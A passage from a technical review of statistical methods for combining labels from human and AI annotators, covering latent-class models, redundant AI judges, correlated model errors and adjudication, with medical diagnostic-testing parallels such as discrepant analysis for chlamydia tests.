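So with 500 patients, the checks miss the problem nearly half the time. They also flagged the wrong tests more often as the dependence got stronger. The residual correlations flagged the pair that shared errors in 15.3% of data sets when the correlation between its errors was 0.5, but in only 9.2% when it was 0.9.

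In a few settings, the check nearly always flagged the pair of tests that shared errors. In the clearest case, the two unrelated tests had sensitivities and specificities of 90%, against 60% for the two that shared errors. The unrelated tests therefore agreed with each other most and determined the latent class. But the independence model had already estimated the accuracies correctly in that setting, so the check tended to identify the right pair when correcting for shared errors was least necessary.

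Okkaoglu and colleagues advise against choosing the dependence structure from these checks alone. They suggest adding one dependence at a time, keeping it if an information criterion improves, and using knowledge of how the tests work. For AI judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend starting with the independence model, adding couplings only if the votes support them, and checking the resulting probabilities against a small labelled sample.

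### Discounting annotators who agree

A simpler approach is to decide which annotators are redundant and give their votes less weight. BP-TD, the method in Berti-Equille, does this within the one-coin model by multiplying each annotator's contribution to a label's score by a weight w. If k annotators belong to the same group, each gets a weight of 1/k, so together they count as about one vote.

Berti-Equille tested BP-TD on 13 AI agents built on five underlying models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, six agents built on Llama 3.2, the largest group, were 43% to 49% accurate, while four built on Qwen 2.5 were 76% to 83% accurate. The Dawid-Skene model's answer matched the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and the model ranked those agents as the most reliable. Its reliability estimates had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the agents' true accuracies.

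Grouping the agents by underlying model raised accuracy from 62.4% for the majority vote to 71.6%, without using any reference labels. A version that grouped agents by how often they gave the same answer reached the same accuracy, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true accuracies. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gain from grouping by underlying model shrank to about three percentage points. Berti-Equille also tried the CARE method for separating quality from bias and a simplified Ising method, since the original Ising method handles only two labels. Neither beat the majority vote on MMLU.

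Grouping agents that make the same errors, instead of all those that give the same answers, seems better but fails when the redundant agents are in the majority. The method has to use its own current estimate of the truth to decide which answers are errors. A redundant majority determines that estimate, so its shared errors look like correct answers and are not discounted. When Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer, this version failed, while the other two still recovered many of the correct answers.

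BP-TD's success on MMLU depended on the largest group being weak. Berti-Equille reran the test on hundreds of smaller panels drawn from the same agents. Discounting beat the majority vote in 98% of randomly drawn panels where the largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of ten points. When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost in 84% of panels, by a median of three points. On TruthfulQA, a test that offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers, discounting lost in most panels of either kind.

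The worked crowds show why, if the five humans form one group and the machine stands alone. In the first pass, the machine's label wins whenever at least one human agrees with it, and ties when all five humans agree on a different label. Since the machine's label never loses, its estimated reliability rises above theirs, and it wins the ties from the second pass on. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the method therefore returns the machine's label on every item.

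Discounting gives 95% accuracy in the shared-misconception crowd, where the Dawid-Skene model gives 79.5%. It loses little accuracy in the independent-errors crowd, where the best possible accuracy is 96.3%. But in the crowd of 90% accurate humans and a 77% accurate machine, discounting gives 77% accuracy and the Dawid-Skene model gives 99%. That crowd produces exactly the same votes as the shared-misconception crowd.

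Grouping annotators by agreement can also penalize an annotator for being right. Suppose the method treats two annotators as redundant if they agree more than 65% of the time. In the independent-errors crowd, each human agrees that often only with the machine. The machine is then redundant with all five humans and gets a sixth of a vote, while each human gets half a vote.

Berti-Equille looked for a statistic that could predict, without reference labels, whether discounting would help. The candidates included how often the largest group's most common answer matched that of the other agents, and how often discounting changed the majority's answer. Across 2,852 panels on four tests, neither predicted the outcome much better than chance. A few labels worked better than any such statistic. On MMLU, picking the agent that did best on five labelled questions was more accurate than discounting by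 underlying model.

### When rival models fit equally well

A model could describe the shared-misconception crowd correctly by treating the true label as the latent class and giving the humans a random effect with two values, one for ordinary items and one for misleading items. It would predict every pattern of votes exactly. The plain Dawid-Skene model makes the same predictions with fewer parameters, but its latent class is the human consensus. An information criterion would therefore favour the Dawid-Skene model, even though it is wrong, and the other checks would not reveal the error.

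Asselineau and colleagues warn that even in medicine, the latent class may correspond to a related condition instead of the one doctors have in mind. They consider the approach most meaningful when the condition is clearly defined and the tests have an established biological basis. For Campylobacter, we have reason to identify the class with infection, because culture grows the bacterium and the other tests detect its DNA or proteins. A person's vote on whether Sydney is the capital of Australia has no such direct connection to the fact, and may reflect only what that person has heard.

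## Entering AI models as annotators

The equations treat an AI model like any other annotator, but they don't specify how many annotators it should count as. A person normally labels an item once, while an AI model can label it a hundred times under a dozen sets of instructions, and most of its answers will repeat one another.

### One vote per machine

The simplest arrangement gives each AI model one vote. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), which examines the skills that employers ask for in job advertisements, is an example from current practice. Two people and an AI model each marked whether an advertisement mentioned a given skill, and the majority label became the ground truth. With two labels and three voters, the machine's vote matters only when the people disagree, so it can never overrule them. If each person were 74% accurate and the machine 95%, with unrelated errors, the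 majority would be right on 91.3% of items, which is worse than using the machine alone. The study treats agreement between the two people as the upper limit of achievable reliability, and that makes sense only if no machine is better at the task than they are. (Whether a machine could replace the people altogether is a separate question, for which researchers use the alternative annotator test, most recently revised in *AltRA-Test* (2026).)

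Fitting a latent-class model also requires choosing starting values and priors for the AI annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI models as the only annotators in a Dawid-Skene model. Votes from two annotators are normally not enough to show which is more accurate, so the study also relied on 400 human labels to start EM and on smoothing that favours accurate annotators. Both choices are sensible, but two annotators' votes can do little to correct a bad start. If the people who supplied the 400 labels shared a misconception, it would probably carry over into the result.

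### An early test with GPT-4

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, tested a mixed panel on a large scale. They split the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers into 3,177 segments, each describing the background, purpose, method or findings of the research, or something else. All the papers appeared in 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 415 workers labelled the segments through two interfaces, a basic one and one with features such as colour-coded labels and a time lock to deter rushing. Each segment received 20 votes through each interface, 127,080 in all.

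GPT-4 received the same instructions as the workers. An earlier study had reported poor results for GPT-4 on this kind of task, but its prompt had left out the full abstract, so He and colleagues included the abstract in theirs. They ran GPT-4 five times and entered the majority answer as a single vote. The reference labels came from a co-author, a biomedical expert who had helped shape the labelling rules.

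GPT-4 alone matched the expert on 83.6% of segments. The best of eight methods for aggregating the workers' votes reached 81.5%, and only after the team discarded every vote from workers it had removed for poor work. The table gives results for five of the methods with the advanced interface.

| Method | All workers | All workers and GPT-4 | Without removed workers | Without removed workers, with GPT-4 |
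|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 51.7% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Full Dawid-Skene | 55.5% | 67.8% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| One-coin Dawid-Skene | 51.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| GLAD | 63.1% | 78.1% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| MACE | 79.8% | 86.9% | 80.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4 supplied only about one vote in 21 but raised the accuracy of the one-coin model by more than 35 percentage points, partly because most of the workers were inaccurate. They were typically right 20% to 30% of the time, and guessing among five labels gives 20%. If wrong votes spread evenly over the four wrong labels, a vote from an annotator with accuracy p has a weight of log(4p/(1 − p)). This weight is 3.0 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for a worker with 30% accuracy, so one GPT-4 vote counts as much as five or six votes from such workers.

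The model still had to infer that GPT-4 was better, starting from a crowd whose majority was usually wrong. Removing the bad workers had almost the same effect as adding GPT-4, and once GPT-4 was included, removing them made hardly any difference. GPT-4 had labelled every segment, so its labels overlapped with every worker's, and EM could probably use them to tell careful workers from careless ones. The result is encouraging for cases where humans outvote a better AI annotator, because a standard method identified GPT-4 as better even though humans outnumbered it 20 to one.

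The full Dawid-Skene model did much worse, perhaps because it has 20 free parameters per worker and the one-coin model has only one. Its precision and recall imply that, when given only the workers' votes, it put about 200 segments in the "other" class, compared with the expert's 21.

Combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's improved on the crowd alone more reliably than on GPT-4 alone. Only two of the 16 combinations of interface and method were more accurate than GPT-4 alone: the one-coin model and MACE, both with the advanced interface. Accuracy had risen with more workers when only the crowd voted, but it generally fell with more workers when GPT-4 was included.

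In the two successful combinations, the crowd was better than GPT-4 at recognizing findings. GPT-4 recognized 78.4% of the segments that the expert had labelled as findings, while the one-coin model recognized 85.3% using the workers' votes, excluding those of the removed workers. Together they recognized 88.1%. He and colleagues found that most of the crowd's corrections to GPT-4's labels were in this class.

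The 87.5% calls for caution, first because the team identified the best methods by comparing them with the expert's labels, which an investigator without an answer key could not do. Someone who had picked the majority vote, the most common choice, would have ended up about 25 to 32 points below GPT-4 alone. Second, the reference labels reflect one person's judgment. A second expert, from computer science, agreed with her on 85.9% of segments, less than the best mixed panel did. Of 200 segments on which GPT-4 differed from her, the paper attributes 82 to ambiguous text. At this level of agreement, it is hard to tell whether a method is finding more true labels or only matching one expert more closely.

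### Fifty people against ChatGPT

Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, added AI votes to seven older crowdsourcing data sets with known answers. Votes from ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, usually helped. With one ChatGPT vote added, GLAD did at least as well as with humans alone on six of the seven sets, and at least as well as ChatGPT alone on five.

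One of the two exceptions was a 24-question quiz on the meaning of Chinese words, which 50 people had answered. The median person got 37.5% right, and ChatGPT got 95.8%. The table shows the results of combining their votes; the row with five humans is an average over 100 random selections.

| Voters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 humans | 62.5% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| 50 humans and 1 ChatGPT run | 62.5% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
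| 50 humans and 3 ChatGPT runs | 70.8% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| 5 humans and 3 ChatGPT runs | 89.7% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| 3 ChatGPT runs | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

On this quiz, the most accurate annotator was an AI model, but the humans outvoted it, and the Dawid-Skene model chose the humans' answer often enough to get a third of the questions wrong. The Dawid-Skene model could not estimate anyone's accuracy well from only 24 questions. But people also seem to have made the same errors. If their wrong answers had been unrelated and spread evenly over the four wrong options, the majority of 50 such people would have been right on roughly 95% of questions. It was right on 62.5%, so people must have favoured the same wrong option on many questions. The people who took the quiz therefore resemble the shared-misconception crowd more than the independent-errors crowd.

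### When less accurate humans still help

Humans who are less accurate than a machine can still improve on it if they tend to be right where it is wrong and there is some way to tell when to listen to them. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used stated confidence for this purpose. For a choice between two options, their method calculates

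log odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

Here x_H is the human's confidence, positive if the human chose the first option and negative if they chose the second, and x_M is the same for the machine. Logistic regression estimates the weights β, which requires known answers for at least a sample of the items.

The main test asked participants to pick the original from each of 100 pairs, made up of an abstract from a neuroscience journal and a copy with altered results. The 171 neuroscientists were less accurate than three versions of Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, but adding a human improved every team of models. The improvement was no longer reliable when the researchers ignored confidence.

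The humans' accuracies show why confidence can matter so much. They were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low and 81.9% when it was high, which corresponds to log-odds weights of 0.54 and 1.51. A machine that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10, so a single human would overrule it only when confident. Without confidence, every human vote would have a weight of 0.84, based on their average accuracy of about 70%. The machine would then win every disagreement with a single human, whose vote would never change the result. In a second task, naming objects in distorted photographs, adding people helped even without using their confidence, but by a smaller margin.

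Yáñez and colleagues chose machines that were only moderately better than the humans, because a vastly superior one may leave the humans nothing to add. In the independent-errors crowd, even five unanimous humans could not change the label if the machine's accuracy were above about 99.5%. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 from 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so adding an ordinary crowd to a current model probably helps less than these studies found, at least on tasks where the model has moved further ahead of the crowd.

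### Ten runs of one machine

Entering repeated runs of the same AI model as separate annotators can make the estimated labels much less accurate, because the runs mostly make the same errors. The practice is tempting because AI labels are cheap. He et al. paid $122 for GPT-4's labels and $4,508 for the human workers' labels.

Suppose a machine's usual answer is right on only 60% of items, and each run returns this answer 98% of the time. An investigator enters ten runs alongside the five humans of the independent-errors crowd, who are each 74% accurate. Two runs agree on 96% of items, and two humans on 61.5%. The Dawid-Skene model fits the votes best when its latent class is the machine's usual answer. It then estimates that each run is 98% accurate and each human 55%, which is how often a human agrees with the machine's usual answer. A run's vote has a weight of 3.89 and a human's has a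 weight of 0.19, so the five humans together count for less than one run.

The resulting labels are right on 60% of items, even though their estimated probabilities are close to 100%. If the investigator had entered the machine once, the weighted vote would have followed the human majority and been right on 88.6%. Even with two identical runs instead of ten, treating their answers as the truth gives a higher likelihood than the correct solution does.

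With a machine that is 95% accurate, the same mistake would be almost harmless, since the labels would be right on 95% of items instead of the best possible 96.3%. With ten runs, the method would also return the accurate machine's answers in the shared-misconception crowd. But it would do the same for a mediocre machine, because it returns the answers of whichever annotator the investigator has copied.

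Li's results show this happening with real votes. On the Chinese quiz, GLAD scored 48.0% with five humans. Adding three runs of ChatGPT brought it to 95.7%, practically ChatGPT's own score. Adding three runs of Vicuna, a much weaker AI model, brought it down to 16.7%, which was Vicuna's own score. On a larger set of 800 pairs of sentences, where the question was whether one sentence follows from the other, going from one Vicuna run to three lowered the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene model from 82.4% to 67.4%. (That model had done oddly badly on this set even with humans alone, at 80.1% against 91.9% for the majority vote. But the majority vote and GLAD also lost four to six points when the extra runs came in.)

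Repeated runs do contain some information, since a model that answers "yes" in six runs out of ten is less certain than one that answers "yes" in all ten. Combining the runs into a single graded vote, such as "always yes", "mostly yes", "mostly no" or "always no", can keep this information. A confusion matrix can have more columns than rows, so the Dawid-Skene model can estimate from the data how strongly each grade indicates each true label. Taking the majority of the runs, as He and colleagues did, is simpler and also avoids counting each run as a separate vote.

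### Annotators who consult the machine

An AI model's vote can also be counted more than once if human annotators use the model to produce their labels. Li cites a study that found Mechanical Turk workers using ChatGPT for their tasks. He et al. concede that some of their own workers may have done so, but think this unlikely because labelling a segment took only seconds, less time than pasting it into a chatbot would have taken.

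A modest amount of copying can reverse a ranking. If five humans who are each 74% accurate alone each copy the answers of the 60% accurate machine on a random 30% of items, their accuracy falls to about 70%. Each human then agrees with the machine on 68.4% of items and with another human on 62.2%. With these agreement rates, the three-annotator formula gives an estimated accuracy of 87% for the machine and 75% for the humans.

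If human annotators agree more with an AI model than with one another, an investigator should ask whether they used the model to produce their labels before concluding that it is the best annotator. Labels collected before such tools existed, or under supervision, are safer for this comparison.

### Nine machines, about two votes

Using different AI models instead of repeated runs of one model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covered more than 350 models in three data sets. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong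 option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.

The study also tried using one AI model as a judge, treating its answers as the reference labels for the other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge was wrong. Scoring against human labels understates an accurate model's performance in the same way.

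Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine AI models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority of these served as the reference. Kohli used a formula from survey research, where interviewing several members of one household yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers:

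effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and if it is 1, they count as a single vote. On the main data set φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6. For the ten runs in the example above, φ is 0.92 and the formula gives 1.08 votes.

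The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. With the same error rates but independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Weighting the votes helped little. The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote, and even weights calculated from the reference labels reached only 72.2%. On a second data set, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of pairs, against 77.7% for the majority and 77.6% for the Dawid-Skene model. The other AI models sometimes outvoted the most accurate one, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. On about one in seven of that paper's questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the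 right answer but the majority did not.

These figures need qualification because Kohli counts any departure from the human majority as an error. If nine machines like the one in the shared-misconception crowd were each 95% accurate with unrelated errors, nearly all of them would be marked wrong against a large human majority on every misleading item. The formula would then value them at 1.3 votes, although they are really worth nine. The same problem affects Kohli's finding that panels of ten people carry four to six effective votes, because mistakes shared by most people do not count as errors when the majority answer is the reference. But the real panel of machines was worth only 1.99 votes on another test, where the task is to choose the better of two answers and the correct choices are set in advance. Human misconceptions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

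*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends using the Dawid-Skene model or GLAD when agreement between AI models is low (kappa below 0.4). This is reasonable for errors that only one model makes. But errors that models share raise kappa, so the labels still need checking when agreement is high.

### Panels without people

Two newer methods address other weaknesses of the Dawid-Skene model on panels of only AI models. The Dawid-Skene model uses only the votes. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) also feeds the text of each item to a small language model, which learns to predict how the judges will vote. In one version, a judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity can vary with the text, so a judge's vote may get more weight on programming than on history. The table compares this version's accuracy with that of simpler methods on panels of eight to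 ten small AI models.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | SkillAggregation | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented facts in dialogue | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| Recognizing truthful answers | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

The gain is substantial only on the first task. About half of it came just from using the text, since the same small language model reached 78.8% when the researchers trained it to reproduce the majority vote. With 1,000 items, the method's results were erratic and did not always beat the majority vote. The researchers also used 250 items with reference labels to choose the method's settings.

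By reading the text, the small language model could in principle help an outvoted judge who is especially good at a recognizable kind of item. But the model learns from the judges' votes, so if most judges believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it would learn to predict that answer. Sun and colleagues assume that the judges err independently once the true label and the text are fixed, but acknowledge that their errors were sometimes correlated.

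Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, deals with small data sets in which judges give ratings, such as one to five for the quality of a summary. A full confusion matrix for five ratings has 25 cells per judge, and with 50 items most of them are nearly empty. AGORA instead places each item on a single scale of quality, θ, and describes each judge with only five numbers:

P(rating is at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

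The four thresholds βₖ reflect how strict the judge is, and α measures how closely the judge's ratings follow θ. Judges with a larger α have more influence on the result.

With only 50 items, an investigator loses little by averaging the ratings instead of using AGORA or the Dawid-Skene model. In samples of 50 summaries from one collection, AGORA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.550, compared with 0.529 for the Dawid-Skene model and 0.526 for the average. With all 1,600 summaries in the collection, AGORA and the Dawid-Skene model were equally good, at 0.556 and 0.555. When Ahn assembled 30 random panels of five judges, the average beat the Dawid-Skene model at 50 items on all three collections tested, and AGORA was at most slightly better than the average.

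AGORA's estimates of how far to trust each judge also correlated with the judge's agreement with human ratings, at between 0.65 and 0.82. But it bases these estimates on how well a judge's ratings fit the scale that best explains all the judges' ratings, and its prior pulls the influence of poorly fitting judges towards zero. A judge that caught factual errors all the others missed would fit poorly, and AGORA would probably treat its ratings as noise, since Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work.

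## Adjudicating the disagreements

If the votes alone cannot settle which annotator is right, the usual next step is *adjudication*, a second review that decides the labels of the disputed items. The review's design affects whether it helps to identify an accurate machine that the humans outvoted.

### Designing a review

When a machine and several people have labelled the same items, an investigator can send the items they disagree on to reviewers. Reviewing only those items takes the least work, but it misses any error that every annotator made. The reviewers could be more people like the original annotators, experts in the subject, or people with the time and instructions to look things up. They may know which label came from the machine, see the labels without their sources, or give their own answer before seeing any labels. Discussion can bring out something that one reviewer overlooked,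 but it can also let the more confident person prevail. The investigator also needs a rule for items the reviewers still disagree on, such as taking a vote, asking a senior reviewer, keeping the original label or dropping the item.

The evidence that adjudicators consult can matter more than any of this. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 claims that peer reviewers had made about machine learning papers. It labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine, once using the discussion between the paper's authors and its reviewers and once using the paper itself. Both times, the same two AI models proposed labels and a human settled their disagreements. The two sets of labels matched on only 175 claims (21.9%), when about 20.4% would be expected to match by chance, given how often each label occurred.

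### Why reviewing only the disputes overstates accuracy

In an invented example, a person and a machine each label 1,000 items, choosing between two labels. The person gets 100 wrong and the machine gets 50 wrong, including 20 items that both get wrong. They therefore disagree on 110 items, 80 that only the person gets wrong and 30 that only the machine gets wrong.

The machine scores 89% against the person's labels. An infallible reviewer then checks the 110 items on which they disagree, and finds the machine right on 80 and the person right on 30. The machine now scores 97%, although its true accuracy is 95%. The reviewer never sees the 20 items on which both gave the same wrong label, so the machine's answers on those still count as correct.

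| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the person's labels | 100% | 89% |
| Score after review of the disputes | 92% | 97% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% |

After a perfect review of the disagreements, each annotator's score equals their true accuracy plus the share of items on which both are wrong. The ranking and the five-point gap are therefore correct, but both annotators look two points more accurate than they are. If the person's errors were unrelated to the machine's, they would both be wrong on only about five items, and the scores would be half a point too high.

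The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreed items too. Here 20 of the 890 agreed labels are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about seven errors. Reviewing that sample would be enough to estimate the machine's accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points, as long as the reviewers recognize errors that both annotators made.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) rechecked sentences that AI models and crowd workers had labeled differently. The models had classified sentences about the minimum wage as arguing for it, arguing against it or making no argument, and their answers were scored against the crowd's labels. In a sample of 200 sentences, OpenAI's o3-mini differed from the crowd on 35 and GPT-4o on 31. Both models differed from the crowd on 20 of the same sentences, so there were 46 to recheck. The crowd's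 label was wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors (28.6%) and 13 of GPT-4o's 31 (41.9%). In a few other cases, both labels were wrong and the third option was correct.

Crediting the models with these answers would raise o3-mini's accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5% and GPT-4o's from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature, because nobody had rechecked the sentences on which the models and the crowd agreed. They suspect that shared errors are very rare. GPT-4o's gain would disappear if 13 of the 169 labels it shared with the crowd (about 8%) were wrong. That rate seems high, since these sentences were probably easier than the disputed ones, but a lower rate would still reduce the gain.

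The recheck's results also depended on what the researchers counted as an argument. GPT-4o did better largely because it answered "no argument" more often. The researchers tended to accept that answer when it was unclear, without the surrounding discussion, which side a sentence supported. Someone with a looser definition could have sided with the crowd.

### Chlamydia tests and discrepant analysis

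Medical laboratories faced this problem when tests that amplify a bacterium's DNA began to compete with culture, the established way to detect chlamydia. The review *Molecular Diagnosis of Sexually Transmitted Chlamydia trachomatis in the United States* describes how culture almost never gives a false positive but misses many infections. When a DNA test found an infection that culture had missed, the result was therefore counted as a false positive, as the outvoted program's was in the mammogram example.

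Laboratories responded with *discrepant analysis*. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green et al., 1998) describes how a laboratory runs one or more further tests on samples that were positive on the new test but negative on the reference test. If these confirm the positive result, the laboratory counts the patient as infected and recalculates the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

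To illustrate the effect, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and gives no false positives. The DNA test detects 63 of those 70 and 27 of the 30 that culture missed, and it gives 18 false positives. Its true sensitivity is therefore 90% (90 of 100), and its true specificity is 98% (882 of 900).

| DNA test | Against culture | After discrepant analysis | True value |
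|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Share of positives that are real infections | 58.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Even with a perfect confirmatory test, discrepant analysis corrects two of the figures but makes the third, sensitivity, too high. It adds the 27 infections that only the DNA test found to the infected total, but not the three that both tests missed, so the recalculated sensitivity is 90 out of 97 instead of 90 out of 100.

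The statistician Alula Hadgu objected that the new test's results help to decide who counts as infected. The laboratory rechecks only results that, if confirmed, would improve the new test's score. Discrepant analysis would raise even a coin toss's score on the same patients. A coin that came up "positive" for half of the infected and half of the healthy patients would have a sensitivity of 50%. Discrepant analysis would find 15 more infections among the patients the coin marked positive, miss the 15 among those it marked negative, and put its sensitivity at 59%.

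The bias can be worse if the confirmatory test shares errors with the new one. Suppose it also amplifies DNA, and contaminated samples cause it to repeat nine of the 18 false alarms. The estimated sensitivity then rises to 93.4% and the estimated specificity to 99.0%, so both are now too high. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, conclude that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is. Trusting culture instead also gives biased estimates, and statisticians argued about which approach was worse. In February 1998 the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, convened four of its advisory panels to discuss how to resolve discrepant results.

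The published figures often follow the pattern in the table. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, resolving the disputes raised a DNA test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positives that were real from 71.0% to 84.3%, while its sensitivity rose only from 93.6% to 94.5%. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* compared two DNA tests and used DNA sequencing to settle their disputes. It reports a sensitivity of 100% for urine samples, which means only that the Xpert test missed none of the infections the study found by other means.

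One way round the problem is to compare the tests with each other instead of estimating how good each one is. Relative sensitivity is the new test's sensitivity divided by culture's:

(infections the new test found / all infections) / (infections culture found / all infections)

The total number of infections cancels out, so it doesn't matter how many both tests missed. In the invented example, the result is 90/70, or 1.29, which is correct. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, applied this to men without symptoms and found two DNA tests nearly one and a half times as sensitive as culture. Since no test can detect more than 100% of infections, culture must have missed at least roughly a third of them.

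The DNA test for chlamydia was therefore better than culture, the reference it was first judged against. We know this mostly from the confirmatory testing, which used other physical evidence from the same patients. The result would have been far less convincing if laboratories had confirmed the DNA test's extra positives by running more cultures.

Other studies change the reference instead. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) examines a method that counts a patient as infected if at least two of four other tests are positive, so the new test doesn't influence its own reference label. But the reference can still be wrong when the four tests share errors, and the paper is about the resulting bias. *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* fitted a latent-class model to all the test results, which avoids the selective retesting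 but again assumes conditional independence.

A simpler safeguard is to report the review's results separately from the main accuracy figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which tested a kit for diagnosing infected joints, ran further DNA tests on the disputed samples and reported the results, but did not recalculate the kit's accuracy. In the 1,000-item example, this would mean publishing the machine's 89% alongside the reviewer's verdicts on the 110 disputes. Readers could then see that 89% is probably too low without taking 97% as the true accuracy.

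### Reviewers who share the misconception

These examples assumed reviewers who were always right, or at least more accurate than the labels they were reviewing. New reviewers from the same population as the original annotators can be much less accurate.

In the shared-misconception crowd, the machine disagrees with the majority human answer on 23% of items. It is right on the misleading ones (19% of all items) and wrong on the ordinary ones (4%), so it is right in about 83% of the disputes. A new human reviewer is right on 90% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the misleading ones, or about 24% of the disputes.

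The independent-errors crowd gives the opposite result. When the machine disagrees with the majority of the five humans in this crowd, the machine is right 71% of the time. A new reviewer is right 74% of the time on these items, the same as on any other item. The table shows how often the final label is right on each crowd's disputed items.

| Who decides the dispute | Independent-errors crowd | Shared-misconception crowd |
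|---|---|---|
| The machine's label stands | 71% | 83% |
| One new reviewer | 74% | 24% |
| Majority of three new reviewers | 83% | 19% |
| Majority of five new reviewers | 89% | 18% |

Adding reviewers therefore improves the decisions in one crowd and worsens them in the other. An investigator who saw only the reviewers' answers would not notice anything wrong in the shared-misconception crowd, because a new reviewer would uphold the popular answer in nine out of ten disputes. The machine's score against the revised labels would rise only from 77% to 79.3%.

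Experts help only if they don't share the misconception. If reviewers are right on 99% of ordinary items, they would also need to be right on about 79% of the misleading ones before their decisions were more accurate than the machine's label. Reviewers can easily reach that accuracy on a claim about the capital of Australia by checking an atlas, but consulting more doctors might not be enough for a medical claim that most doctors learned in training and that later research overturned.

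### When people reviewed the machine's objections

In recent studies of *hallucinations*, statements by AI models that are false or have no support in their source, reviewers sided with the AI annotator quite often. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked two collections of news summaries that human annotators had already judged for accuracy. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported content, give a reason and quote the first offending words. If the two models and the original label did not all agree, two members of the research team adjudicated.

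The first collection, QAGS-C, had 41 such disputes among its 235 summaries. The second, SummEval, had 242 among 1,600, and the adjudicators reviewed the first 100 disputes. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models on 15 of 21 summaries in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval.

In the version of SummEval that Atasoy and colleagues used, a summary counted as accurate only if all three expert annotators had given it the highest score for consistency with the article. In 34 of the 100 disputes, both models reported an error in a summary that met this standard, and the adjudicators agreed with the models in all 34.

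After the review, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. On SummEval, the gains were 3.8 and 2.3 percentage points, but Atasoy and colleagues had to assume that the 142 disputes nobody reviewed would have been decided the same way as the first 100. They also assumed that a label was correct whenever both models and the dataset agreed on it. If only six of the 194 agreed labels in QAGS-C were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would fall to 93.6%.

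Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first read the answers section by section. GPT-5 then checked the same sections. The 834 sections that went to adjudication came from four sources:

- 402 on which the first readers disagreed;
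- 389 in which only GPT-5 had reported an error;
- 35 from answers with a deliberately inserted error that everyone had missed;
- 8 in which the first readers had found an error and GPT-5 had not.

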